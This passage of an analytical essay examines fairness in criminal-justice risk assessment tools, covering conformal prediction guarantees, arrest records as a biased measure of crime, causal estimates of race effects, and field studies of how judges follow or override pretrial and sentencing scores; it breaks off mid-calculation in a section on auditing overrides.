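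A larger collection of groups gives a stronger guarantee but larger prediction sets. van der Laan and Alaa note that the more predictors a tool has, the smaller the collection must be to keep the sets equally informative. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that Gibbs and colleagues' sets were much larger than the ideal in practice. Their method also has to calculate a new cut-off for each person. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to groups defined partly by outcome, such as people under 30 who are not later arrested.

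### Multicalibration

Another approach is to correct the risk scores before making any prediction sets. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A multicalibrated tool is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. If the collection includes people under 30 and people with long records, a score of 30 percent means about the same for both groups.

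The developer reaches this by correcting the scores repeatedly. Starting with any model, the developer looks for a group and a score at which the actual arrest rate differs from the score by more than a set tolerance. If people under 30 with a score of 30 percent have an arrest rate of 40 percent, the developer raises their scores to 40 percent. This may worsen the calibration of an overlapping group, so the developer repeats the search until no group is outside the tolerance.

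The search must end because every correction makes the scores more accurate. Correcting an average error of *d* lowers the mean squared error among the people affected by *d*². If each correction affects at least 1 percent of people and moves their scores by at least 5 points, it lowers the error for the whole population by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. The error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections. In practice, the developer needs enough data to avoid correcting for chance patterns, so the groups have to be large.

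Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the final model need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. This makes multicalibration a practical way to remove some careless averaging, as with the batch labels in the modified coin example. But its guarantee still covers only averages within the chosen groups. Zhang and Candès note that a related method for prediction sets has no guarantee when the number of cases is limited, and can fall short of its target.

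Van der Laan and Alaa suggest guaranteeing coverage among people who receive the same forecast, rather than within groups based on predictors. Kuchibhotla and Berk's localised method does this for three broad forecasts. Since a forecast is a single number, adding predictors does not increase the number of groups. If the model's probabilities are accurate for every combination of predictors, outcomes are equally hard to predict for people with the same probability of arrest, and this guarantee comes close to the full one. But a developer cannot check whether the probabilities are accurate for rare combinations.

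### Finding the sub-groups that a tool fails

A department can look for failures even if it cannot rule them out. In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict where the first model's prediction sets will fail. They build the first model on half of the data, apply it to the other half and mark each set as right or wrong. The second model then learns to use a person's predictors to estimate the chance that the set is right. They repeat the process five times and average the results to reduce the influence of any one random split.

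Zhou and colleagues' index is the average distance between these estimates and the target. In the earlier example, a tool with a 70 percent target is right for 98 percent of one half of a caseload and 43 percent of the other. If the second model estimated both figures correctly, the index would be 27.5 points, of which 13.5 come from too little coverage and 14 from too much. They acknowledge that estimating coverage for each kind of person can be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes. The index may therefore be low only because the second model missed a problem, though a high index is still good evidence of one.

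Zhang and Candès tested several methods on data about violent crime rates in US communities. A random forest predicted each community's rate from 99 features, and the target was 90 percent coverage. They then searched for the slice of communities with the worst coverage, where a slice was any group of communities whose weighted combination of features, such as unemployment and poverty, fell within a given range. Ordinary conformal prediction had about 90 percent coverage overall but only about 80 percent in the worst slice. Three newer methods, including the one by Gibbs and colleagues, brought coverage in the worst slice close to 90 percent.

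Of these methods, only Zhang and Candès's own kept its ranges about as short as the ordinary ones. It groups communities by how far the model's predictions tend to miss, so two very different places can be in the same group if the model is equally unreliable about both. The result is encouraging, but it concerns the crime rates of places, not reoffending by individuals. It also concerns a numerical prediction, and coverage is easier to fine-tune for a number than for a choice among three outcomes.

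### When equal coverage helps people unequally

In the experiments where equal coverage helped some groups more than others, Cresswell and colleagues also measured how much coverage and list length differed between groups. They randomly assigned 50 people to each version of each task. In one version, the lists came from a method that controls only their average length.

The table compares the average guarantee with equal coverage. The last two rows give the improvement in the odds of a correct answer for the group that the sets helped most, divided by the improvement for the group they helped least. A value of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

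| | Photographs | Biographies | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in coverage, average guarantee | 11.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Largest gap in coverage, equal coverage | 2.6 points | 0.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Largest gap in list length, average guarantee | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Largest gap in list length, equal coverage | 3.16 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Ratio of benefits, average guarantee | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
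| Ratio of benefits, equal coverage | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.28 |

Some of the effects for individual groups could be due to chance, as Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern is the same in all three tasks.

Their recommendation to equalise the length of the lists instead has weaker support. In the biography task, the method that controls only average length produced lists for women and men that differed in length by only 0.01. Yet the benefits were about as unequal as with equal coverage, with a ratio of 1.34. An agency that cares about fair decisions would have to test the decisions themselves, since neither coverage nor list length is a reliable substitute.

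### When policing or the law changes

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones, but policing and the law may change while a tool is in use.

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) offers a guarantee that still holds when the mix of groups changes, for example if people under 30 grow from 30 to 50 percent of the caseload. The method weights each group's past cases to match the new mix, but it assumes that outcomes within each group follow the same pattern as before.

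A change in policing can break that assumption. Suppose the police start making arrests for a minor offence they used to ignore, and the share of some group with no new arrest falls from 75 to 60 percent. A set containing only "no arrest" used to meet a 70 percent target for this group and now misses it. Reweighting the old cases does not help, because none of them reflects current policing.

The department would also be slow to notice a fall. About 20,500 people a year began probation in Kuchibhotla and Berk's data. If the department had 128 equally large groups, each would gain about 160 people a year. Collecting 384 new cases per group would take nearly two and a half years, and the last of them would need another two years of follow-up. A fall as large as 15 points could be detected with fewer cases. The department could use first-year results, as Ohlin did to correct the Illinois parole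 table, but it would rely on the old cut-offs until those results came in.

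## Whether people with the same record are alike

Even if a department could guarantee coverage for every combination of predictor values, each guarantee would be an average over the people who share that combination. Suppose 100 Black men and 100 White men are all 26 years old and have five prior arrests. The tool does not use race, so it gives all 200 the prediction set "no arrest, nonviolent". If the set includes the actual outcome for 90 of the White men and 70 of the Black men, coverage for the 200 men is 80 percent. An official who relies on that figure will not know that the set is wrong three times as often for the Black men as for the White men.

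With equal numbers of each race, an 80 percent guarantee can be met even if coverage differs between them by as much as 100 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. Overall coverage also depends on the racial mix. In a county where four-fifths of these men were Black, it would be 74 percent, with no change in anyone's behaviour.

A department can look for such gaps by counting coverage separately for each race. With 100 men of each race, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But usually far fewer people match exactly on all 17 predictors, and the count also depends on accurate records of race. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except the people they designated as Black.

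Even a well-measured gap has several possible explanations. The Black men might commit more violence, the police might arrest them more readily for the same conduct, or five arrests might reflect different pasts for the two groups.

### Arrest as a measure of crime

Police made an arrest for only 45.6 percent of violent offences and 17.6 percent of property offences in 2017, according to FBI figures that Mayson cites, and many other crimes never come to police attention. A forecast of arrest therefore tends to understate the chance that someone will commit a crime, although wrongful arrests have the opposite effect. If police catch one group's offenders more often, the forecast understates that group's risk by less, so its members look more dangerous than other people who offend just as often.

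Researchers can measure this effect for drug offences by surveying people about their drug use, whether or not the police have caught them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey-based estimates that Black people are 12.5 percent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences. Those shares imply nearly three times as many arrests per user among Black people as among everyone else.

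Violence is harder to measure. In 2017, Black people were arrested for murder and robbery at about seven times the rate of White people. Mayson writes that gaps like this could come from unequal enforcement and unequal offending, but takes no position on how much each contributes. She attributes any difference in offending to segregation and poverty. She reports that the researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp regard arrest for violence as a valid measure of offending, free of racial skew in enforcement. Bao and colleagues cite a later study that found that arrest rates for violent crime varied with features of the offence, including race. Arrest for violence is probably a better measure than arrest for any offence, but a developer cannot assume that it is neutral.

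Courts may detain people to stop them from fleeing, but many people who miss a court date do so because of trouble with work, transport or childcare. A tool trained on missed dates therefore overstates the risk of flight, and probably does so most for poor defendants.

### Prior arrests and where police patrol

Policing affects the predictors as well as the outcome. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests meant little for a Black man there, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. They hardly ever arrested White men, so a White man with three arrests was probably a serious risk.

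Suppose police made an arrest for one in five of the Black man's offences and one in ten of the White man's. Three arrests would then represent 15 offences by the Black man and 30 by the White man. A tool that does not use race would give them the same forecast. If both men and the police carry on as before, that forecast is right about arrests, since each man can expect the same number, but wrong about crime, since the White man offends twice as often. If the police began to arrest both men at the same rate per offence, the forecast would be wrong about arrests too, because the White man would be arrested twice as often.

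A tool can be calibrated to arrests for both races and still misjudge the risk of crime, because unequal policing affects both the past record and the future arrests it predicts. Some developers have found that past arrests or misdemeanour convictions predict less well for Black people. According to Mayson, they usually respond by dropping the predictor, which makes the tool less accurate. The alternative is to let the tool weight an arrest differently by race.

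The best-known defence of criminal history as a predictor is Skeem and Lowenkamp's *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), a study of the tool that federal probation officers use after conviction. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Black people had higher average scores, and criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that the tool was unlikely to be biased, in part because they did not consider criminal history a proxy for race. But the 66 percent figure does not explain why the records differed. It is equally consistent with heavier policing having lengthened Black people's records and with a real difference in past offending.

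### Outcomes that nobody observes

A tool can learn only from people who were free to reoffend. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White defendants have the same record. In each group, 60 have a 20 percent chance of a new arrest and 40 have a 50 percent chance, depending on something judges can see but the tool does not record. The average risk in each group is 32 percent. Judges release every White defendant but detain 30 of the 40 riskier Black defendants.

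The records will show new arrests for 32 percent of the White defendants and 24 percent of the 70 Black defendants whom judges released. A tool trained on all 170 would forecast a 29 percent risk for everyone with this record, which is too low for both groups. Yet a check on the released defendants would suggest that the tool overstates risk for Black defendants, even though the two groups are equally risky.

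The direction of this error depends on how well judges choose whom to detain. If they detained people at random, the released defendants would be typical of the whole group and the forecast would be right. If they mostly detained harmless people, the forecast would be too high. Bao and colleagues describe the problem but do not measure it. The best evidence comes from comparing lenient and strict judges, as the New York bail study did.

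Probation records have a related gap, because someone sent back to jail for breaking a rule of supervision has less chance to be arrested for a new crime and may be counted as a success. This lowers risk forecasts, especially for people under close supervision, whose officers are more likely to notice a broken rule.

Bao and colleagues list four flaws in ProPublica's COMPAS data. The cutoff for high risk is arbitrary. The two-year follow-up includes arrests after a case has closed, which overstates the risk before trial. The follow-up also treats people with and without a new arrest differently, the mistake that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found. The data cover a restricted range of scores, which can make a tool look worse at telling people apart than it is. Bao and colleagues advise against using such data as a standard test for new fairness methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*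 (2022), a survey of the field's data, adds that an algorithm's true fairness may differ greatly from what is measured on biased records.

### Four models and conflicting verdicts

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, shows how much a judgment of a tool's fairness depends on the definition of fairness used. Joshi trained four kinds of model on National Institute of Justice records. The counts in the paper's results add up to 25,750 people, although its text gives 250,000. Unlike most tools in use, the models used race as a predictor. Their forecasts were correct for 66 to 74 percent of people.

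| Measure | Difference between races |
|---|---|
| Share forecast not to reoffend | White people higher by 2.3 to 6.4 points |
| Wrong forecasts of reoffending, among people who did not reoffend | Black people higher by 4.2 to 8.8 points |
| Wrong forecasts of no reoffending, among people who reoffended | White people higher by 1.8 to 2.9 points in three models, Black people by 0.1 in one |
| Share of forecasts of no reoffending that proved right | White people higher by 1.2 to 5.0 points |

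Joshi counts the first two results as bias against Black people and the last as bias against White people, who seem to have needed stronger evidence of safety to get a favorable forecast. Only the gradient boosting model passed a test of equal calibration. Differences in both directions are expected when base rates differ, so one cannot tell from the table whether the records or the models are at fault.

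Another of Joshi's tests addresses more directly whether equal records mean the same thing. Joshi changed each person's recorded race, kept everything else the same and ran the models again. In one model, listing White people as Black changed 265 forecasts from reoffending to not reoffending. Listing Black people as White changed 354 forecasts from not reoffending to reoffending. No forecast changed in the opposite direction. For people near the threshold, the model predicted lower risk from the same record if the person was listed as Black, as one would expect from Mayson's New Orleans example. Gradient boosting showed the same tendency, but the other two models showed no clear tendency.

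Joshi also paired each person with the most similar person of the other race and concluded that all four models were biased against Black people, but this result is weak. In the model with the 265 changes, 49 percent of White people had a different forecast from their Black match. Random pairs would have differed about 46 percent of the time, so the matched people were not alike in the ways that affected the model's forecasts. In the logistic regression model, Black people had a better forecast than their White match more often than they had a worse one, which contradicts Joshi's conclusion.

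### Estimating what race causes

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai try to measure the effect of race directly. They use ProPublica's COMPAS data and several methods of comparing similar people, some of which weight or match cases so that Black people and others have the same mix of characteristics. They estimate that being Black raises a person's risk score by 12 to 19 percent.

That estimate is a causal effect only if the comparison controls for everything else that differs by race and affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list, which include age, sex, marital status and custody status, contain no count of prior arrests or convictions. Black defendants in Broward were more likely to have prior arrests, so the estimate probably includes the effect of longer records. Chouldechova adjusted for prior offences and still found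 a racial gap in high-risk labels, so there may well be an effect, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's estimate of its size is unreliable.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, explain why better data might not settle the matter. They separate three links between race and a risk score:

- The direct effect is the change in the score if a White person were Black but kept the same criminal record.
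- The indirect effect is the change if the person stayed White but had the record that he or she would have had if Black.
- The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone were White, because of shared causes such as birthplace.

Nobody can observe the record a person would have had as a member of another race. Several causal models can fit the same data but imply different records, so Rho and colleagues calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. They first use the data to narrow down which variables could cause which, and discard the possibilities that conflict with background knowledge. They then sample many models that fit the data and report the range that contains most of the results.

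Rho and colleagues report that the positive effect of being Black on COMPAS scores is spurious, which conflicts with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's claim that race itself causes higher scores. But "spurious" is a technical label and does not mean the difference is innocent. Their example treats birthplace as a cause of race, perhaps because of historical segregation. Someone who regards growing up in a segregated neighbourhood as part of what it means to be Black in America would count its effects as effects of race.

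### Whether fairness must cost accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that making these tools fairer reduces their accuracy less than people think, because arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Officials care about crime, especially violent crime, and a tool that predicts fewer arrests of Black people might predict their crimes just as well or better.

The test used a model that had to rate equal shares of Black people and others as low risk. The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, and the table below uses the sense from the article's conclusion.

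| | Black people, ordinary model | Black people, equal shares | Others, ordinary model | Others, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 403 of 621 | 607 of 621 | 541 of 623 | 614 of 623 |
| Rated low risk, new offence on record | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Rated high risk, no new offence on record | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |

The constrained model achieved equality by rating almost everybody low risk. It moved a net 204 Black people into the low-risk group, 143 of whom had a new offence on record. This would improve the forecasts of crime only if more than half of the 204 had committed no crime. Even if all 61 people without a recorded new offence were innocent, at least 42 of the 143 would have to be innocent too.

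Unequal policing does not make that likely. If police catch a man with drugs because they patrol his street more heavily, he has still committed the offence. The bias is that they fail to catch drug users elsewhere, and correcting for it would mean raising the forecasts for other people. The constrained model also lowered the forecasts for those people, and missed 47 more new offences among them.

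The argument is stronger if only violent crime matters, because many of the 143 may have been arrested for minor offences. But then the obvious remedy is to train the tool on arrests for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these arrests are rare, so a developer may have too few to train the tool on. That is a real difficulty, but it does not show that equalising forecasts of any arrest would bring those forecasts closer to the risk of violence. The two also accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

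The results support them better under a milder constraint, which required similar error rates instead of equal shares. The number of correct forecasts for Black people barely changed, falling from 463 to 461 of 621. The model wrongly rated 69 fewer Black people high risk but missed 71 more who had a new offence on record. This is an improvement only if one considers a false alarm somewhat worse than a missed offence. The error rates also remained unequal, as the model missed 51 percent of the Black people with a new offence and 72 percent of the other people with one.

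### Which facts may count

Better data could show that a fact distinguishes people with the same record, but not whether a tool should be allowed to use that fact. Sex is a useful test case because either including it or leaving it out seems unfair to someone.

Suppose that 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women with a certain record reoffend, and that four in five people with this record are men. A tool that doesn't consider sex then assigns everyone with this record a 36 percent risk, which is 4 percentage points too low for the men and 16 too high for the women.

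Adding sex as a predictor can help women or hurt men, depending on the threshold. If the threshold is between 20 and 36 percent, adding sex changes every woman's forecast to no arrest and leaves the men's forecasts unchanged. If it is between 36 and 40 percent, adding sex changes every man's forecast to arrest and leaves the women's unchanged. Women therefore have grounds to complain if a county with a threshold of 30 percent leaves sex out, and men do if a county with a threshold of 38 percent adds it.

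The purpose of the decision can help decide between these complaints. A sentence is partly a judgement of blame, and a man is no more to blame than a woman who committed the same crime with the same record. They are similarly situated for that purpose, so his sex should not lengthen his sentence. Supervision and bail conditions are meant to prevent future offences, so a real difference in risk between men and women is relevant. The case for considering sex in these decisions is fairly good, particularly when doing so spares women a burden without adding one for men.

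This reasoning holds only if the difference in arrests reflects a difference in conduct. Mayson's question about unequal enforcement applies to sex as well as race. If police more often let women go with a warning, a tool that uses sex will repeat that leniency. A county should compare arrests with other evidence, such as self-reported offending, before it relies on the difference. Because there is strong evidence of unequal enforcement by race for at least some crimes, accuracy alone cannot justify using race to raise anyone's forecast.

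Rho and colleagues found that being old rather than young directly lowers a COMPAS score. Using age is easier to defend than using sex in one respect, because older people were once young, so a rule that is harder on the young burdens most people at some point in their lives. But a person confined at 22 does not get those years back, and youth usually reduces blame, so age is a better reason for closer supervision than for a longer sentence.

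A juvenile record, unlike age or sex, describes things a person may have done. If a tool ignores it, two 19-year-olds with no adult arrests look the same even if one had several arrests for robbery at 15. If the tool counts it, an adult can lose freedom for conduct that the law treated as less blameworthy and the police may have noticed only because of where the person lived as a child. Bao and colleagues raise similar questions about convictions for acts that are no longer crimes, and about how long a missed court date should count against someone. They cite research in which recent and changeable facts predicted about as well as older criminal history. A developer can test whether that holds locally by building the tool with and without the juvenile record. If the two versions are about equally accurate, the developer has little reason to include the record.

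## Whether officials treat people with the same score alike

Even after a county settles which facts a tool may use, officials can treat people with the same score differently, because in most places the tool's recommendations are not binding. A judge may follow a recommendation of release for one defendant and override it for another with the same score. The tool makes decisions consistent only to the extent that officials follow it, and in field studies from Utah, Wisconsin, Kentucky and Virginia, they often did not.

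### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment calculates its scores from a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It separately rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violence. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

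In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed the newest trial, which covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges received the assessment for a random half of defendants. They decided online, using the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and any search they made of the defendant's record. There was no hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could argue.

An earlier trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. There, officials called commissioners hold a live hearing soon after arrest. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, so which ones came with the assessment was essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

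In both trials, the researchers knew the tool's recommendation even when the judge did not. In the table, "release" means release without cash bail, and each figure is a share of all cases in its column.

| | Utah, judge without assessment | Utah, judge with assessment | Dane, judge without assessment | Dane, judge with assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% | 54.1% | 57.3% |
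| Tool recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Tool did not recommend release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool did not recommend release, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The assessment had a small effect on judges' decisions in both places. In Utah, their decisions matched the tool's assessment in 42 percent of cases when they didn't have it and 48 percent when they did. In Dane County, agreement rose from 70 percent to just over 75 percent.

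Officials in Utah and Dane County, Wisconsin, also overrode the tool in opposite directions. Utah judges who saw the assessment set cash bail for 72 percent of the people it recommended releasing. Dane County commissioners did so for 11 percent, and most of their overrides were decisions not to set cash bail when the tool recommended it. The two places have different cases and different rules for turning scores into recommendations, so the gap does not reflect officials' attitudes alone.

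*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on Dane County, found that the assessment modestly shifted decisions towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, release without cash bail occurred in 45 percent of cases with the assessment and 58 percent without it. But the outcomes that the county had hoped to improve did not improve. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the assessment and 27 percent without it, and the trial found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

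Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and bail may have little effect on conduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would offend or miss court if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay it. If the assessment changed about 6 percent of decisions, and the defendants affected were typical, it could have altered the conduct of about 3 defendants in 1,000, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

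The trial may also have understated the assessment's influence. The same commissioners decided cases with and without it, so they could have applied what they learned from the scores to cases without scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulated judges based on the Dane County data to study how biases in judges' behaviour would change the estimated effect.

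Evaluations without random assignment are harder to interpret. Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026) examined New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, but both places introduced the assessment alongside diversion programmes and other reforms, any of which could have changed the number of people in jail.

Imai and colleagues also question whether two people with the same score are alike in the way that matters for bail. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without bail. Suppose two defendants would each commit a crime if released without bail, but cash bail would prevent only one of the crimes. They are equally risky, but the reason for setting bail applies to only one. Researchers cannot observe whether bail would change what a particular defendant does, because a court makes only one decision in each case, but they can estimate how well different ways of deciding perform on average.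 In Utah, the result depended on a value judgment about how harmful cash bail is. The more harm Imai and colleagues assigned to it, the better the decisions made with the assessment looked, since judges who saw the assessment set cash bail less often.

### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky's tool scored defendants on 12 yes-or-no questions, with 7 points for a pending case. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges learned the level but not the exact score (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90 percent of cases qualified, but before the law judges had granted such release in only about a third.

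Megan Stevenson's study of more than one million Kentucky cases, summarised in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased release. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The median judge overrode the recommendation for 63 percent of these defendants. Stevenson also found that the law's effects faded over time as judges returned to their old habits.

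*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) compares bail decisions before and after the law in about 142,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the formula itself stayed the same. Because other changes made at the same time could also have affected bail, the study uses high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, as a comparison group. The recommendation raised the share of White defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points.

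Before the law took effect, Black and White defendants with the same score received similar bail decisions. Afterwards, White defendants at low or moderate risk were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail. Among all defendants, the gap was 9.3 points. It would still have been 3.3 points if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, because Black defendants were more likely to have high scores.

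Most of the difference came from judges in different places responding differently to the law, rather than from individual judges treating their Black and White defendants differently. When Albright accounted for each judge's response to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants had responded less. An invented example shows how this can happen with two judges whose defendants all have the same score.

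| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 900 | 100 | 60% of each race |
| City judge | 300 | 300 | 40% of each race |
| Both judges together | 1,200 | 400 | 55% of White and 45% of Black defendants |

Neither judge treats the races differently, but Black defendants fare worse across the state as a whole. Any defendant in the city, Black or White, can complain that a judge elsewhere would probably have released someone with the same score. But three-quarters of the Black defendants are in the city, compared with one-quarter of the White defendants, so the harm falls mainly on Black defendants.

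Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame when someone they release commits a crime, and that it may give less protection in racially mixed places. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. Stevenson's article, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, also suggests that geography matters. Before the law took effect, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be in jail before trial. The gap later reversed, partly because rural judges responded more strongly than other judges. A 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves the racial comparison out of its main results.

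### Virginia and the young

Judges may also depart from a score because they care about something besides reoffending. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia began giving judges risk scores for felony sentencing. They found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

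Age was part of the reason. The tool counted youth as a risk factor, but judges systematically gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. If people with the same risk are similarly situated, the judges favoured the young. But a sentence also expresses blame, which youth usually reduces. On that view, a young and an older defendant with the same score were not similarly situated, and the judges were correcting for something the score left out. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have sent fewer people to prison, but with slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young.

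The judges who used their discretion to spare the young also followed recommendations of leniency more often for White defendants, according to an abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). The defence based on blame does not cover this pattern, because race has no bearing on blame. The pattern needs some other explanation, such as differences between courts like those in Kentucky.

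### When an override is right

A defendant's risk can also justify an override, if the judge knows something about that risk that the tool does not record. In the Utah data, among people for whom the tool recommended release but whose judge had not seen the recommendation, 9.8 percent of those released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14 percent of those given cash bail. The judges may have recognised a riskier group, although time in jail could itself have affected later arrests.

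To judge whether overrides are accurate, researchers have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues made this estimate for a large mid-Atlantic city, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. Following the tool would have meant releasing the 70 people with the lowest scores, some of whom this judge detained. More lenient judges released most people with such scores, so their cases can be used to estimate how the detained people might have behaved. Say that 15 percent of those released failed when judges released 80 percent of low-scoring defendants, and 16 percent failed when judges released 90 percent. If a judge had released all of them, about 17 percent would probably have failed, or about 12 of the 70. The first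 judge's releases led to two more failures than that, so the overrides made the decisions worse.

Fixing the number released matters because a lenient judge would otherwise look inaccurate just for releasing more people, a choice that may reflect a different view of how bad detention is.

Most judges in the city did worse than the tool by this test. Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random. However, a tenth of judges beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

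The skilled judges had about as much experience as the less skilled judges and overrode the tool about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used facts the tool did not have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

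The officials also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Two defendants with the same record could therefore receive different decisions because one had a hearing soon after such an arrest.

The method extrapolates from lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone below a threshold. It also assumes judges should care only about misconduct. That is the legal standard for bail in that city, but the same test would be unfair to Virginia's sentencing judges.

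In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool in every case would have produced more errors than leaving decisions to the commissioners. This seems to conflict with the results of Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool when both released the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while commissioners set it in about 25 percent. Many of the extra errors came from setting cash bail for people who would not have offended. A tool that ranks people better than a judge can still make more mistakes if officials choose a bad threshold, although in Dane County the scores seem to have ranked people poorly as well.

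### Testing whether overrides are unequal

Overrides can be accurate and still unequal, so a study has to test for both accuracy and equality. Suppose that, among defendants with the same score, judges override a recommendation of release for 40 percent of Black defendants but only 25 percent of White defendants. If the judges are acting on private knowledge of risk, the Black defendants should be riskier on average than the White defendants. Researchers can estimate both averages from the cases of lenient judges, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. If the averages are about equal, knowledge of risk becomes a much less likely explanation for the extra overrides.

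Albright's study did not include such a test, so it does not prove that Kentucky judges were wrong about the Black defendants whose recommendations they overrode. Judges made similar bail decisions for the two races before the law, which is evidence against the idea that they knew something the score missed, since they would have known it then too. That evidence is not conclusive, because the law mainly affected people for whom judges had previously required money bail, and the two races might have differed more within that group.

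### Reasons, audits and binding rules

The mildest remedy is to make judges explain their overrides. Kentucky required a reason, but Albright describes how a judge could satisfy the rule by saying a few words, such as "flight risk," to an officer on the phone. That phrase only restates the conclusion. A stricter rule would require the judge to write down a specific fact that the score does not already count. An appeals court could then review the reason. The county could also check whether people to whom that fact applies, such as those with an out-of-state address, do worse than others with the same score, and tell judges if they don't.

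The effect of requiring written reasons is uncertain because none of these field studies tested it. In *Judging Risk*, the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan criticize the lack of detailed rules on risk assessment in criminal justice and of standards for reviewing its use. Such rules and standards would give written reasons more force. Having to explain overrides also makes them more work. That would probably help in Utah, where most overrides were harsh, but in Dane County it might discourage commissioners from sparing people needless cash bail.

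Audits can find patterns that can't be seen in any single explanation. An auditor would compare how often judges override the tool for Black and White defendants within narrow score bands. In Kentucky, Black defendants had an average score of 6.4 and White defendants 5.3, so a difference in treatment within a broad band, such as 6 to 13, could partly reflect a difference in scores.

Narrow bands leave fewer cases to compare. If judges override the tool for 40 percent of 200 Black defendants and 30 percent of 800 White defendants, the margin of error for the difference is

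1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 800)

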